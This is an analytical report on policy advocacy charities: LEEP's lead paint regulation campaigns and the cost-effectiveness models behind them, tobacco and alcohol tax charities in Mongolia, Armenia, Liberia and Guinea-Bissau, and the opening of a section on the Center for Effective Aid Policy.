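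For the repeat study, LEEP and the PSQCA bought 119 cans of paint in eight cities in August and September 2024. According to LEEP's *Pakistan Follow-up Paint Study Results* (2025), the market share of brands that sell oil-based lead paint for homes fell from about 88% in 2021 to 41% in 2024. The laboratory detected no lead in paint from twenty brands that used to sell paint high in lead, including eight of the country's largest. The twenty brands together hold about 47% of the market.

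The remaining 41% rests mostly on an assumption. Brands that failed the test account for only about 7% of the market. The other 34% belongs to informal manufacturers, whose paint nobody tested. LEEP assumes this paint still contains lead. If some of these manufacturers use lead-free pigments, the true figure is below 41%.

One part of the study's method, though, favours a good result. LEEP bought more cans up to September 2025 from manufacturers that had changed their formulas, so the 2024 figure includes changes made in 2025. An earlier LEEP review described an unnamed country, almost certainly Pakistan, where the share had fallen from 87% to 58% by 2024. The extra purchases probably explain most of the difference between 58% and 41%. These changes are real if the new paint is lead-free, but LEEP bought more cans only from brands that had improved, so it would have missed any that had started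 using lead again.

The progress looks much smaller when measured by brands instead of sales. The Karachi journalist Zaib pointed out in *Pakistan sees sharp drop in lead paint* that 59 of 84 brands in the repeat study, or 70%, were still over the limit, compared with 81% in the first. One sample contained 82,000 ppm of lead. But the two percentages are hard to compare, because the repeat study covered four times as many brands and probably included many small ones that the first had missed. As in Malawi, market share is the better guide to how many homes get lead paint, but the count of brands shows how much work the regulator has left.

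The PSQCA sent notices to 37 brands between May and December 2025, and LEEP also reports recalls and penalties. Zaib doubted that this would last if LEEP left, because LEEP has supplied expertise, free help for manufacturers and access to American laboratories. Three Pakistani laboratories have since passed accuracy checks, but in 2022 a state laboratory reported no lead in samples to which a researcher had added it. The head of the PSQCA replied that the work was a national agenda and did not depend on LEEP.

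### Ghana starts from a low base

Ghana also reached LEEP's goal of cutting lead paint's market share by more than half, but it had much less lead paint to begin with. In April 2023, only six of 59 samples (10%) were over the limit, and LEEP rated four of the five offending brands unpopular and the fifth moderately popular, based on its market research. Ghana had lowered its limit from 600 to 90 ppm two months earlier, and LEEP acknowledges that the standards authority did this before LEEP arrived. A 2013 study had found too much lead in six of 18 samples, so lead paint may well have been declining for years, although the two studies tested mostly different paints.

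LEEP probably sped up the end of that decline. The two largest makers of lead paint in the study said they had switched away from lead after seeing the results, and by the end of 2025 regulators had warned companies that make more than half of the country's lead paint.

Ghana's standards authority licenses local manufacturers and can take them to court, but the 2023 rules did not cover imports or water-based paint. The environment agency was already working on a regulation to close this gap. In July 2026, one of its officials said that Ghana still lacked legislation to enforce the lead limit and that a draft should reach Parliament by the end of the year (Oppong-Ansah, 2026, *EPA urges paint industry to phase out lead-based products*).

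### Is LEEP still a small team?

Donaldson joined the two founders as a third director. She had been through Charity Entrepreneurship's programme the year before. Her doctorate was on volcanoes, so she too was a generalist. The organisation has since grown much faster than the number of countries it works in.

| | Countries | Government action | Staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 3 | 1 commitment | 2 founders at launch | $73,292 |
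| Second year | 9 | 2 commitments | – | – |
| 2024 | 31 | 2 regulations in place | 19 | $1.6 million |
| 2025 | 40 | 7 regulations in place | 43 | $4.9 million |

LEEP spent about $24,000 per country in the first year, $51,000 in 2024 and $122,000 in 2025. Some of the increase paid for work on lead in spices, eyeliner and plastic dishes, and $870,000 of its total 2025 spending was grants to government agencies and other nonprofits. LEEP expected to grow at a similar rate in 2026, which would take its spending to nearly $15 million.

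LEEP has about one employee per country, which is still small compared with any ministry or paint industry it deals with, but a seed grant would no longer cover its costs. Two or three people got the commitment in Malawi and began work in several other countries, including Niger, which adopted a rule three years later. Most of the regulations came after LEEP could afford programme managers, a paint technologist and specialists in research and industry. A new founder can expect to repeat the early work, but would need much more money to expand it as LEEP did.

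LEEP's funding has not always been secure. In September 2024 the American aid agency USAID awarded it $5 million for work in 33 countries. By the following April, LEEP had received $1.3 million and assumed the rest would not come. Its work continued without much disruption because other donors had given it unrestricted money. LEEP also tries to raise three years of funding for each country, so it can promise governments help for long enough to pass and enforce a rule.

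### Where progress is slower

LEEP found that progress was slower and less certain in upper-middle-income countries such as Indonesia, Viet Nam and Türkiye, where governments are more complex and bureaucratic. Donaldson also told Gertler that industry pushes back in a few countries, particularly those with larger and more powerful manufacturers. LEEP's early countries may therefore have been easier than the ones it is now entering, and its record there could lead readers to overestimate its chances in the next ten.

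Small manufacturers are another difficulty. LEEP can usually persuade companies with half of the lead paint market to start replacing their pigments, since a few large firms often hold that share. Reaching 80% or more means finding many small workshops and dealing with them one at a time. LEEP has met its higher goal only in Colombia, and describes the best way to reach the rest of the market as an open question. Donaldson thinks lead paint could fall by 80% worldwide within about eight years, but doesn't expect to eliminate all of it.

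Penalties are rarer still. LEEP's goals for 2026 were to increase the number of countries that issue them from one, Pakistan, to three, and to double the number with regulations to 14. LEEP has since reported a study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where lead paint made up 55% of the samples, and new grants to local groups and governments. Even if LEEP meets both goals, much of the world will still lack a rule to enforce. In October 2026 the World Health Organization said that fewer than half of all countries had confirmed binding controls on lead paint, allAfrica (2026) reported.

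## Estimating what the lead paint campaigns changed

Since paint tests alone can't show what a campaign was worth, one has to estimate it. The usual method multiplies four numbers:

Expected benefit = probability of success × share of credit × years brought forward × benefit per year

The probability of success is the chance that officials enforce the rule. The share of credit is the part of the result due to one organisation when several worked for it. The benefit per year is the harm the rule prevents in each year gained by introducing it sooner. Dividing the total cost by the expected benefit gives the cost per unit of benefit.

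Suppose a $200,000 campaign has a 50% chance of bringing a rule forward by four years, the rule averts 1,000 DALYs a year, and the campaign gets half the credit if it succeeds. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 4 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 DALYs, at $200 per DALY.

Suppose a minister signs a rule only because one group supplied a paint study and another supplied a draft. Each group can truthfully say that the whole benefit depended on it, but adding the two claims counts the benefit twice. Dividing the credit between the groups solves that problem. But a charity that compares the world with and without itself has already made a deduction, because it counts only the years it added. If it also divides the credit, it may deduct twice for the same thing.

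### LEEP's model of Malawi

In April 2021 LEEP published a model comparing what would happen in Malawi with and without its work. The model assumes that the Bureau of Standards would start enforcing its lead rule after one year with LEEP's help. Otherwise, enforcement would start after nine years, once someone else had tested the paint and taken the results to the government. LEEP calls the eight-year difference a guess. It put the probability of success at 80% because the Bureau had already confirmed in writing that it would act, and it made no separate deduction for credit due to others.

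To estimate the benefit per year, LEEP started with the roughly 3.4 million children in Malawi who had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. It divided this number by 18 to estimate that about 189,000 children become poisoned each year, and attributed 20% of these cases, or roughly 38,000, to paint. It took the damage to health from the Global Burden of Disease Study and the lost earnings from a 2013 paper by Attina and Trasande, who assumed that each lost IQ point lowers earnings by 2%. LEEP used 1% to be cautious. It then counted 2.8 years of income as one DALY and discounted future costs and benefits by 4% a year, so a benefit 20 years away counts for less than half as much as one today.

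LEEP also assumed that manufacturers would comply slowly, with 25% compliance in the first year of enforcement, 50% in the second and 100% only after 15 years. The later market results, measured by lead ingredients, were better than LEEP had assumed.

The estimate was about $12 per DALY-equivalent, averaged over many runs of the model, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. With a single best guess for each input, the model gives $8.

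In a later version, LEEP reported a median of $14, with a 90% interval of $6 to $47. The average was $18, up from $12 in the earlier version. The only major change was that the World Bank had raised its estimate of Malawi's income per person from $1,104 to $1,589, so a given loss in dollars equalled fewer years of income and therefore fewer DALY-equivalents.

According to a summary of the later version, LEEP expected to avert about 43,000 DALY-equivalents over 20 years for about $590,000, or just under $14 each. The 43,000 probably already allows for the 80% chance of success. If so, each year brought forward is worth about 6,700 DALY-equivalents, and the formula becomes 0.8 × 1 × 8 × 6,700.

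### If the rule would have come sooner anyway

Halving the eight years would nearly double the cost per DALY-equivalent. LEEP's own spending, which it estimated at $80,000 a year for five years, would stay the same, but the government's enforcement costs would fall because LEEP counts them only for the years the campaign added. LEEP estimated these costs at $75,000 a year and counted half, because it assumed officials would otherwise have spent the money on something less useful.

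The third column below scales the original $12 using those costs, before discounting, assuming the benefit is proportional to the number of years. The last column shows LEEP's own results from the later version.

| Years brought forward | Costs counted | Cost per DALY-equivalent, scaled from $12 | LEEP's later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $850,000 | $10 | $12 |
| 8 | $700,000 | $12 | $14 |
| 4 | $550,000 | $19 | $21 |
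| 2 | $475,000 | $33 | – |

If another group would have persuaded the Bureau two years later, LEEP's work cost a little under three times as much per unit of benefit as LEEP estimated, though it was still cheap.

Two years may be too pessimistic for Malawi, since the Bureau had not acted on the 2017 paint study. But more and more countries were restricting lead in paint, which David Bernard and Jason Schukraft of the research group Rethink Priorities called "global momentum" and counted among the uncertainties about funding such work. The group's *Global lead exposure report* (2022) still recommended LEEP as one of two organisations for donors who wanted to fund direct work on lead.

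In an interview with Erich, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, Coulter agreed that the trend was real but thought it came from active campaigning. In Malawi, she said, someone else would have had to test the paint and take the results to the government, and she knew of nobody who planned to. She said the same of Zimbabwe.

She explains why Malawi would not have changed by itself, but not how soon another campaigner would have arrived. Before LEEP existed, the American charity evaluator GiveWell recommended a grant for the International Pollutants Elimination Network's lead paint campaigns in Southeast Asia and Bangladesh. With more money, the network might have found a partner in Malawi too.

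*Exposure to Lead Paint in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Kudymowa, Dickson and colleagues, 2023), a Rethink Priorities report commissioned by GiveWell, estimates that 19% to 27% of people in these countries lived without a lead paint ban in 2022. To model the trend, it assumes that this share would fall by one percentage point a year. If the share started at 23%, the last people would wait 23 years for a ban, and the average wait would be 11 to 12 years. Campaigns that doubled the pace would halve the wait, bringing bans forward by about six years on average. That is not far from LEEP's figure of eight years, but the one-point rate is also an assumption.

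The right number of years also differs between countries. Ghana had lowered its limit before LEEP arrived, so eight years would be far too high there. In Nigeria, if LEEP and SRADev together brought the regulation forward by four years and LEEP deserves a quarter of the credit, LEEP could claim one year. But Nigeria has more than ten times as many people as Malawi, so if its paint is equally harmful, that one year could prevent more harm than all eight in Malawi.

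### How much lead comes from paint

Another guess in the model affects the result more than the years brought forward. In its documentation and summary, LEEP changed one input at a time and recalculated the median, which was originally $14.

| Input | LEEP's assumption | Less favourable value | Cost per DALY-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lead exposure that comes from paint | 20% | 5% | $48 |
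| Discount rate | 4% | 7.5% | $34 |
| Earnings lost per IQ point | 1% | 0.5% | $23 |
| Years brought forward | 8 | 4 | $21 |
| Compliance in the second year | 50% | 25% | $17 |

LEEP found no data on how much of the lead in children's blood comes from paint in poorer countries. Researchers had estimated the share in the United States at 70% once petrol no longer contained lead, and LEEP lowered this estimate to 20% for Malawi. Kudymowa and colleagues estimated about 7.5%, with a 90% interval of 2% to 15%. They reached this figure by comparing their estimate that lead paint lowers lifetime earnings in low- and middle-income countries by about 0.3% with LEEP's estimate that lead from all sources lowers them by about 4%. They stress that their estimate is also highly uncertain, and it covers many countries, whose homes may have more or less paint than Malawi's.

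At 7.5%, the Malawi programme would cost roughly $35 per DALY-equivalent. If it also brought change forward by only two years, the cost would be roughly $100, about seven times LEEP's estimate. For comparison, LEEP calculated that giving cash to poor families through the charity GiveDirectly costs about $836 per DALY-equivalent.

The conclusion that LEEP's work in Malawi did more good per dollar than cash transfers would hold even if the estimate contained two large errors at once. The evidence for cash is much stronger, though, because researchers have studied GiveDirectly extensively. The estimate is too imprecise to rank LEEP against a charity that costs, say, $50 per DALY-equivalent, because reasonable assumptions can put LEEP's cost above or below that figure.

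A rule can also be very valuable even if the campaign for it was not. The World Bank's *Massive Returns* puts the benefits of abolishing lead in paint in Malawi at more than $100 for every dollar spent, but this is the return on the policy itself. If Malawi would have enforced its rule a month later without LEEP, the policy would be worth just as much and LEEP's campaign would be worth almost nothing.

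### The 2024 model

By 2024 LEEP had built a new model of 13 country programmes. It estimated an average cost of $4.49 per DALY-equivalent, with a 90% interval of $0.78 to $12.93. LEEP had changed both the set of countries and the method, so the fall from the earlier estimate of $14 does not mean that its work had become three times as efficient.

LEEP now estimates how much an average person gains by avoiding lead paint in childhood and multiplies this by the number of people who avoid it. It expects the programmes to avert about 900,000 DALY-equivalents through 2100. Only 145,000 of these, or 16%, are years of healthy life. The rest are lost income, which LEEP converts at 2.5 years of income per DALY. At the earlier rate of 2.8 years, the income part would be about a tenth smaller. A donor who cares only about health would pay about $28 per DALY.

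One of the most influential inputs appears to be how much living in a home with lead paint raises a child's blood lead level. Kudymowa and colleagues needed the same number, but found few studies that measured it and none that established cause and effect. LEEP also had to guess when enforcement would begin, because it had not yet begun in most of the 13 countries. LEEP describes the model as "mostly predictive". The 90% interval is based on the staff's judgment of how uncertain each input is and does not account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

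LEEP's cost projection may already be out of date. It put the total for all 13 programmes at about $4 million, including government spending, or roughly $310,000 per country. If a typical programme lasts five years and each year costs close to the 2025 average of $122,000 per country, the paint work will cost more per DALY-equivalent than LEEP predicted, even if it delivers all the projected benefits.

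### Outside assessments

LEEP asked Dan Wahl, who had written about lead before, to review its first model. His *LEEP Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2021) rebuilt the health part from population forecasts and data on disease by age. It projected that harm from lead would keep falling without a rule, and counted only children born after the rule as beneficiaries. Its total was within a factor of two of LEEP's, though Wahl later added that differing assumptions might make the comparison invalid. Because he kept LEEP's eight-year counterfactual, his review gives some reassurance about the health calculation but none about that assumption. He also didn't closely examine lost earnings, which make up about 80% of the benefit.

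Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimates in *Lead Exposure Elimination Project* that the expected cost of preventing one child's lead exposure was $1.66 as of August 2023. This figure isn't directly comparable with the $4.49 for a year of healthy life, because one child's exposure usually takes away much less than a year.

A total of children protected means little unless readers know how much each child gains, and LEEP's own models differ widely on this. In the Malawi model, 215,000 fewer children have lead poisoning, at about $2.70 each, and each gains the equivalent of about ten weeks of healthy life. In the 2024 model, 46.6 million people avoid growing up with lead paint at home, at about nine cents each, and each gains the equivalent of about one week. The gap is partly because the newer model runs to 2100 and discounts distant benefits heavily. LEEP has since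 estimated that its programmes, if they succeed, will protect 97.8 million children over 35 years.

The endorsements from Charity Navigator and Giving What We Can are not independent estimates, because both rely on the same Founders Pledge calculation. Charity Navigator gives LEEP 100 out of 100 for impact, but bases the score on Founders Pledge's assessments. Giving What We Can repeats the $1.66 figure and states that it does not evaluate individual charities itself.

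GiveWell did not fund LEEP in its early days, even though it was already interested in lead paint. In 2020, James Snowden, who worked on lead at GiveWell and later at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), doubted that people without strong networks and expertise could get far in policy advocacy. In *AMA James Snowden Open Philanthropy*, an October 2024 question-and-answer session, he said he had changed his mind about how quickly capable people can acquire both, especially in neglected fields. But he thought paint was a wise choice for LEEP's founders because regulating it is fairly technocratic. His new view is encouraging for generalist founders who choose a similar problem, but he did not extend it to contested ones.

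GiveWell itself gives such models limited weight. GiveWell's *Pure Earth*, an account of a grant to another group that works on lead, says the cost-effectiveness model was not the primary argument for the grant. GiveWell also expected to learn more about the problem from the work it funded.

### Why a single victory is weak evidence

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, questions whether anyone can measure advocacy this way. It compares two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Supporters of both had spent more than a decade building coalitions, winning over businesses and reaching the public. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have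 been mostly "dumb luck".

If so, one result is weak evidence about the probability of success. A campaign with a 10% chance sometimes wins, and its leaders will tell other advocates to copy its tactics. Even tactics that worked may fail the next time, because opponents adapt. When phone calls to Congress were rare, legislators took them as a sign of wide support, but the calls lost nearly all their influence once every campaign organised them.

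Early milestones can mislead too. A small first law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or alert opponents who had not been paying attention. Because many groups usually work on the same law, Teles and Schmitt thought it was almost impossible to evaluate one project by itself.

Lead paint is an easier case than either of their cases. LEEP had few opponents, it was often the only group working on lead paint in a country, and a laboratory can check the result. LEEP is also repeating much the same campaign in 40 countries, so donors will eventually be able to see how often a paint study leads to an enforced rule, rather than inferring the odds from Malawi alone. They will still have to judge how much of the credit belongs to LEEP and how many years sooner the rules came because of its work.

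Teles and Schmitt advised funders to judge all their grants together over as long a period as possible. This matters for interpreting LEEP's numbers, because LEEP is well known partly for having succeeded. If an incubator funded ten equally expensive policy charities and only LEEP achieved anything, the Malawi cost of $14 per DALY-equivalent would rise to about $140 for the ten together. That might still be worthwhile, and it is closer to what a donor can expect when choosing among new charities that have no results yet.

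They also suggested evaluating the advocates more than any one campaign. Funders would look at whether an organisation notices and adapts to changes, and whether people in its field trust it. By that standard, some of the best evidence about LEEP comes from outside its models. It changed its plans in Malawi and Botswana when the facts were not what it had expected, and it published the targets it missed.

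This approach also has weaknesses, because the people who know an organisation best may be its friends or its rivals for funding, and Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their importance. A professional evaluator replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the field had more to offer than randomised trials. Evaluators can write down how an advocate expects change to happen, then check later which assumptions were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, published in the same journal, proposed scoring projects on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions, to support expert judgement.

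In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview with both men 12 years after their article, Teles said he wanted organisations to measure what helps them improve, but worried that such measures turn into audits once donors start looking at them. LEEP's models can be useful for helping an organisation improve. A founder who learns that the result depends heavily on how much lead comes from paint knows what to research next, even if they don't believe the $14 estimate.

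A longer view would also include what happens after a rule takes effect. Teles and Schmitt contrast the deregulation of American airlines, which lasted despite strong early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which later changes gradually undid. LEEP's estimates for Malawi assume that compliance keeps rising for 15 years, but LEEP budgeted for only five years in the country. Much of the predicted benefit therefore depends on whether the Bureau keeps testing paint after LEEP leaves.

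## Tobacco tax campaigns against an organised industry

In 2019, Charity Entrepreneurship launched two small charities to campaign for tobacco taxes, and in 2023 it launched a third. They asked for a policy as narrow as LEEP's, but the tobacco industry was a far richer opponent. It also stood to lose sales, because a tobacco tax works only if people buy less tobacco. A paint maker can stop using lead and still sell paint, much as an AI company can publish a safety plan and still sell its models.

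### How a tobacco tax lowers smoking

An excise is a tax on one kind of product, charged as a fixed sum per pack or as a share of the price. Companies usually pass it on to smokers. In low- and middle-income countries, a 10% rise in the retail price of tobacco cuts consumption by about 5%, according to J.T. Stanley's *Taxing Tobacco* (2023). Some smokers quit, others smoke less, and some young people never start. Because tax is only part of the price, the price rises by a smaller percentage than the tax does. If tax makes up 40% of the price of a pack, raising the tax by a fifth adds 8% to the price, and consumption falls by about 4%.

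On paper, the case for raising tobacco taxes is very strong, because tobacco kills more than 8 million people a year and the tax brings in government revenue. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that tax make up at least 75% of the retail price. According to Concentric Policies, a charity launched in 2023, only 13 countries outside Europe had reached that level by late that year. Charity Entrepreneurship forecast that a campaign in Mongolia would cost $51 per DALY averted, and Open Philanthropy put the figure for Indonesia at $30. Both forecasts account for the risk of failure, with Charity Entrepreneurship assuming a 27% chance of success and Open Philanthropy only 10%.

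The 27% is an average from 159 case studies, and it is probably too high because people rarely write up failed campaigns. Good Policies, one of the 2019 charities, pointed this out when it launched. The forecasts may also overstate the health benefit. Sales fall partly because smokers cut down, and someone who goes from twenty cigarettes a day to ten keeps much of the risk. Stanley accepted in the comments under his post that this could inflate the estimates.

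Tobacco control is also less neglected than lead. GiveWell said in the same comments that it had estimated spending at $0.24 per unit of harm for tobacco policy and $0.07 for lead. Most of the tobacco money goes to about a dozen of the worst-affected countries, so a new charity looking for a country with little funding tends to end up in a small one with fewer smokers.

### Good Policies in Mongolia and Armenia

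Caleb Parikh launched Good Policies in November 2019 with a plan for a pilot in Mongolia, where many people smoked and he knew of no other campaign for higher tobacco taxes. Joel Burke soon joined him and took on the work in Armenia. More than half of Armenian men smoked, and a new government was considering a tobacco bill that covered almost everything except tax.

The founders thought established groups paid too much attention to health ministries, most of which already wanted higher taxes. Finance ministries have more say over tax law, and they worry about jobs, inflation and the loss of a large taxpayer. Good Policies planned to give them forecasts of how much money a tax would raise in their own country and how many people would stop smoking. Few local groups could do this modelling, and the founders expected many local economists had worked for tobacco companies.

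By early 2020, several Mongolian groups had agreed to join the campaign, and the founders were asking one of the two main parties to put tobacco control in its manifesto for the June election. In Armenia, the health ministry supported them, but the finance ministry was sceptical. The founders had good introductions in both countries, but neither government had made a commitment.

Good Policies estimated that its work would cost $40 to $49 per DALY. The estimate assumed a 5% chance of raising the excise by 20%, counted the benefit of bringing the increase forward by one year, and attributed the whole effect to the charity. The founders sought to raise $200,000 for 2020 and expected to stop serious work if they raised less than $100,000. The charity closed that year, largely because of the pandemic, according to Stanley. The founders had chosen tobacco partly because they found it uncontroversial,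 and had hoped to apply their experience to other fields later, including AI safety.

Armenia then improved its cigarette taxes without them. According to Economics for Health's *Armenia Fact Sheet*, by 2022 tax made up a larger share of the price and was better structured, although cigarettes had become no less affordable. If Good Policies had survived, its founders could easily have believed they had helped cause this. A campaign in Mongolia would probably have had the same problem. Stanley and Moritz von Knebel modelled a 20% increase there and estimated an 82.5% chance in any given year that the government would act unprompted. On that estimate, even a successful campaign would cost about $156 per DALY, including the government's costs.

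The other 2019 charity, the Policy Entrepreneurship Network, worked in Ukraine. Burke had co-founded it with Michał Trzęsimiech but left within months, and the charity lost half of its $50,000 budget. Experts advised Trzęsimiech to join people already working on tobacco instead of starting from scratch, so the charity built a website for LIFE, a Ukrainian advocacy group, on the costs of smoking. LIFE presented it at a press conference in July 2020. The charity shut down at the end of that year. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Policy Entrepreneurship Network* attributes this to the failed co-founder pairing, trouble raising money and the pandemic.

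Neither charity lasted long enough to seriously fight the industry, so their closures are better evidence about small grants and bad timing than about the strength of the tobacco lobby. Their seed grants were about a fifth of what Charity Entrepreneurship was giving by 2023.

### Concentric Policies in Liberia and Guinea-Bissau

Stanley thought the best reason for pessimism about tobacco taxes was that the lobby might be "absurdly hard" to beat. He still founded Concentric Policies with Sam Emerman in 2023. They received a $93,000 seed grant, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Concentric Policies*, and within about three months had contacted seven health ministries and met with four of them.

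Concentric Policies' two founders were its only staff in the first year, which ended in September 2024, and they spent about $80,000. The charity reports about eight months of full-time work on Liberia and just over three on Guinea-Bissau, which together make up about half of two people's working time for a year.

Liberia had a tobacco tax but had almost stopped collecting it. Excise revenue from tobacco peaked at over $3 million in 2013. The finance ministry reported $158,000 from tobacco imports in 2022 and $6,000 in 2023. Liberians were still smoking, but almost none of the tobacco on sale was taxed, so a higher rate would have changed little. If collection stayed the same, doubling the rate would have raised at most another $6,000 and would not have changed the price of untaxed cigarettes.

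Guinea-Bissau had a similar problem. In 2022 it passed large tax increases on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks, but two years later it had not put them into effect. So in both countries, Concentric's tax work mainly meant getting governments to collect taxes already in law. It also worked on rules for packaging and sales. The projections below are from its update of about November 2024.

| Goal | Projected DALYs averted | Projected cost per DALY | Position in late 2024 |
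|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea-Bissau passes a general tobacco control law | 113,467 over 15 years | $18 | No law |
| Guinea-Bissau applies its 2022 tobacco tax increases | 42,957 over 10 years | $23 | Not applied |
| Liberia adds plain packaging and stronger warnings to a health bill | 20,660 over 15 years | $48 | Bill stalled in the Senate |
| Liberia raises tobacco tax compliance to 25% | 19,610 over 10 years | $51 | Almost no tobacco taxed |

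Concentric had not reached any of these goals, so the range of $18 to $51 per DALY is what it hoped to achieve. More than half of the projected benefit would come from the general law in Guinea-Bissau, which is not a tax.

Concentric Policies also estimated that its first year had been 10 to 13 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. In a note to one of its estimates, it counted only two years of benefit because the government planned to replace its goods and services tax, and it described its own share of the credit as "fairly low due to role of IMF" (the International Monetary Fund). The note probably belongs to the first-year estimate, since the projections in the table run for 10 or 15 years. If so, the founders may have contributed to a small tax change that the IMF might have secured without them. The IMF often asks governments to raise more revenue in return for loans, which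 makes it a useful ally for tax campaigners, but its involvement also makes it hard to argue that the campaigners were needed.

### Liberia and Guinea-Bissau by late 2026

Concentric's last public update appears to be from November 2024, when it was trying to raise $100,000 to continue through 2025. It is unclear from public sources whether it still operates.

Liberia doesn't seem to have passed the stronger rules. In late 2025 it still required no health warnings on cigarette packs, according to GSTHR's *Liberia Background*, published on a website with industry-linked funding. An undated Ministry of Health notice describes a working group drafting a roadmap for a new tobacco policy and bill. In March 2026 the country was still moving towards joining the international agreement against illicit tobacco, according to WHO's *African Countries Step Up Action to Strengthen Tobacco Tax Administration*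 (2026).

Guinea-Bissau scored 0.5 out of 5 for its cigarette taxes in 2024, the most recent year with figures (Economics for Health, 2026). GSTHR lists no excise on cigarettes there.

If either country starts collecting more, Concentric will be one of several possible causes. Officials from both attended a World Bank workshop on excise taxes in West Africa in 2024. Liberia's state news agency, LINA, reported in *WATAF Calls For Stronger Regional Action On Tobacco Taxation* (2026) that governments in the region met in August 2026 to review their common rules on tobacco excise.

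None of the three charities is known to have won a new tobacco excise. That is disappointing, but three attempts are too few to show whether each charity's chance of success was closer to 27% or 5%. Even at 27%, all three would fail about 39% of the time.

### How the Philippines and Ukraine raised their taxes

Campaigns have beaten the tobacco industry in the Philippines, which passed a large tax increase in 2012, and in Ukraine, which passed a seven-year series of increases in 2017. Hoe, Weiger and Cohen's *The battle to increase tobacco taxes* (2021) uses 37 interviews to examine how these campaigns succeeded.

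The Philippines used to tax cigarettes in four price tiers, and older brands stayed in the tier set by their 1996 price, so they were taxed less than newer rivals. The finance department had wanted reform since the mid-1990s. Its chance came in 2010, when Benigno Aquino became president and needed money for the universal health care he had promised. Advocates from several organisations got people close to him to suggest the tobacco tax, and in 2011 he made it part of his legislative agenda.

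The finance and health departments worked with doctors' associations, youth and women's groups, and an organisation of former smokers made ill by tobacco. Action for Economic Reform, a think tank that the finance department already trusted, gave the coalition credibility on tax. The World Bank helped work out what tax rate would pay for health care. A core group met regularly to agree on tactics and passed them on to the other members.

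The tobacco companies lobbied legislators, used front groups and argued that the tax would encourage smuggling and hurt the poor. Advocates replied that Philippine cigarettes would still be cheaper than those in neighbouring countries, so smugglers would have little reason to bring more in. When the chairman of the Senate's tax committee filed a bill with the low rate that Philip Morris favoured, advocates held daily rallies against him, and the president pressed him to give up the post. Even then, the final bill got through a closed committee by one vote.

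Ukraine's coalition was smaller and included the finance ministry, LIFE, a local researcher who could produce figures quickly, and the World Bank, whose country director could reach the most senior officials. The government needed money after Russia's 2014 invasion, and an agreement with the European Union called for an excise of at least 90 euros per 1,000 cigarettes. The law raised the tax by nearly 30% in 2018 and then by 20% a year until 2024.

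The industry still seems to have weakened the tax. Company representatives attended an emergency meeting of the parliamentary tax committee, where members set the tax in Ukrainian hryvnias instead of euros and made the yearly inflation adjustment optional. Tobacco companies had obtained the same switch to hryvnias in 1999, and cigarettes became cheaper until 2008. *The lobbying strategy is to keep excise as low as possible* (Krasovsky, 2010) reports that they had also won a tax cut in 1993–94 by promising that it would raise revenue, which it did not.

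Advocates in both countries benefited from divisions among the companies. British American Tobacco supported the Philippine reform because it would end the advantage of older brands. Advocates there also accepted a lower tax on alcohol so that drinks companies would not join the tobacco companies in opposing the bill.

The Philippine law seems to have worked. The share of adults who smoke fell from 28.3% in 2009 to 18.5% in 2021, partly because of the tax and other tobacco laws, according to *Tobacco control policies that influence Filipino adults who smoke* (2026). But tax still makes up only 55% of the price of cigarettes.

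Hoe and colleagues studied two campaigns that won, so they cannot tell how often equally broad coalitions lose. Almost everyone they approached on the industry's side refused an interview. They had funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies' tobacco programme, which supports work of this kind.

### What a team of two can do

Two founders cannot supply most of what these coalitions had. They could not have put Aquino in office or negotiated Ukraine's agreement with the European Union, and a seed grant that lasts about a year would have covered only a small part of the Philippine campaign. But they could do one job that nobody else in a coalition is doing. Good Policies seems to have chosen a sensible one, because Hoe and colleagues found that economists whom finance officials respected were important in both countries. That respect came partly from long relationships, so two newcomers would probably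 have needed a local partner who already had it. *Sri Lanka and Nepal Case Study* describes a similar arrangement, which Cancer Research UK funded from 2019 to 2024. An outside organisation ran a tobacco programme with one local think tank in Nepal and another in Sri Lanka.

This advice conflicts with how the incubated charities chose their countries. They looked for places where nobody else was campaigning, partly so that any success would clearly be theirs. LEEP could do that because it seldom needed allies to overcome opposition, but a charity opposing the tobacco industry in such a place would have no coalition to join.

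The Center for Alcohol Policy Solutions, which Charity Entrepreneurship launched in 2021, dealt with this by joining a larger initiative. It began in Sri Lanka with a $63,000 seed grant and a forecast of $128 per DALY. Its clearest early result was modest. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record* credits it with helping to bring about an agreement between the government and the UN Development Programme to prepare an economic case for alcohol taxes. It then joined RESET Alcohol, a $15 million initiative funded by GiveWell, and secured about $800,000 a year for two and a half years. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Center for Alcohol Policy Solutions*, last updated in 2023, reports no new tax law and estimates that a campaign like this needs at least $750,000 to start. The seed grant, about a twelfth of that, paid for early reports and the proposal to join RESET.

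## The Center for Effective Aid Policy and the cost of a broad mission

Mathias Bonde and Jacob Wood founded the Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP) in October 2022 to get rich countries to spend foreign aid on programmes that do more good for the money. This goal was much broader than that of the tobacco charities, which knew which taxes they wanted to raise. Bonde and Wood left Charity Entrepreneurship's programme with $160,000, and neither had worked in international development. CEAP closed in May 2024 and published a candid post-mortem by Bonde, who by then was running it without Wood.

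The idea was attractive because governments were spending about $180 billion a year on aid, so a small improvement could be worth far more than the charity would ever cost. Charity Entrepreneurship's 2023 profile, *Center for Effective Aid Policy*, forecast that the work would do 50 to 100 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, after allowing for a 1% to 5% chance of success. For the average to be that high, a success would have to do at least 1,000 times as much good per dollar as cash. At those odds, at least 19 in 20 such attempts would fail, so the closure alone is hardly evidence that the forecast was wrong, and how the charity failed is more informative.

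### Four countries in a year and a half

When the Center for Effective Aid Policy launched, it had three plans and had not settled on a country. It would write a guide to cash-benchmarking, a way of comparing aid programmes with cash grants, and campaign against aid cuts. It would also train students for careers in aid policy if nobody else would.

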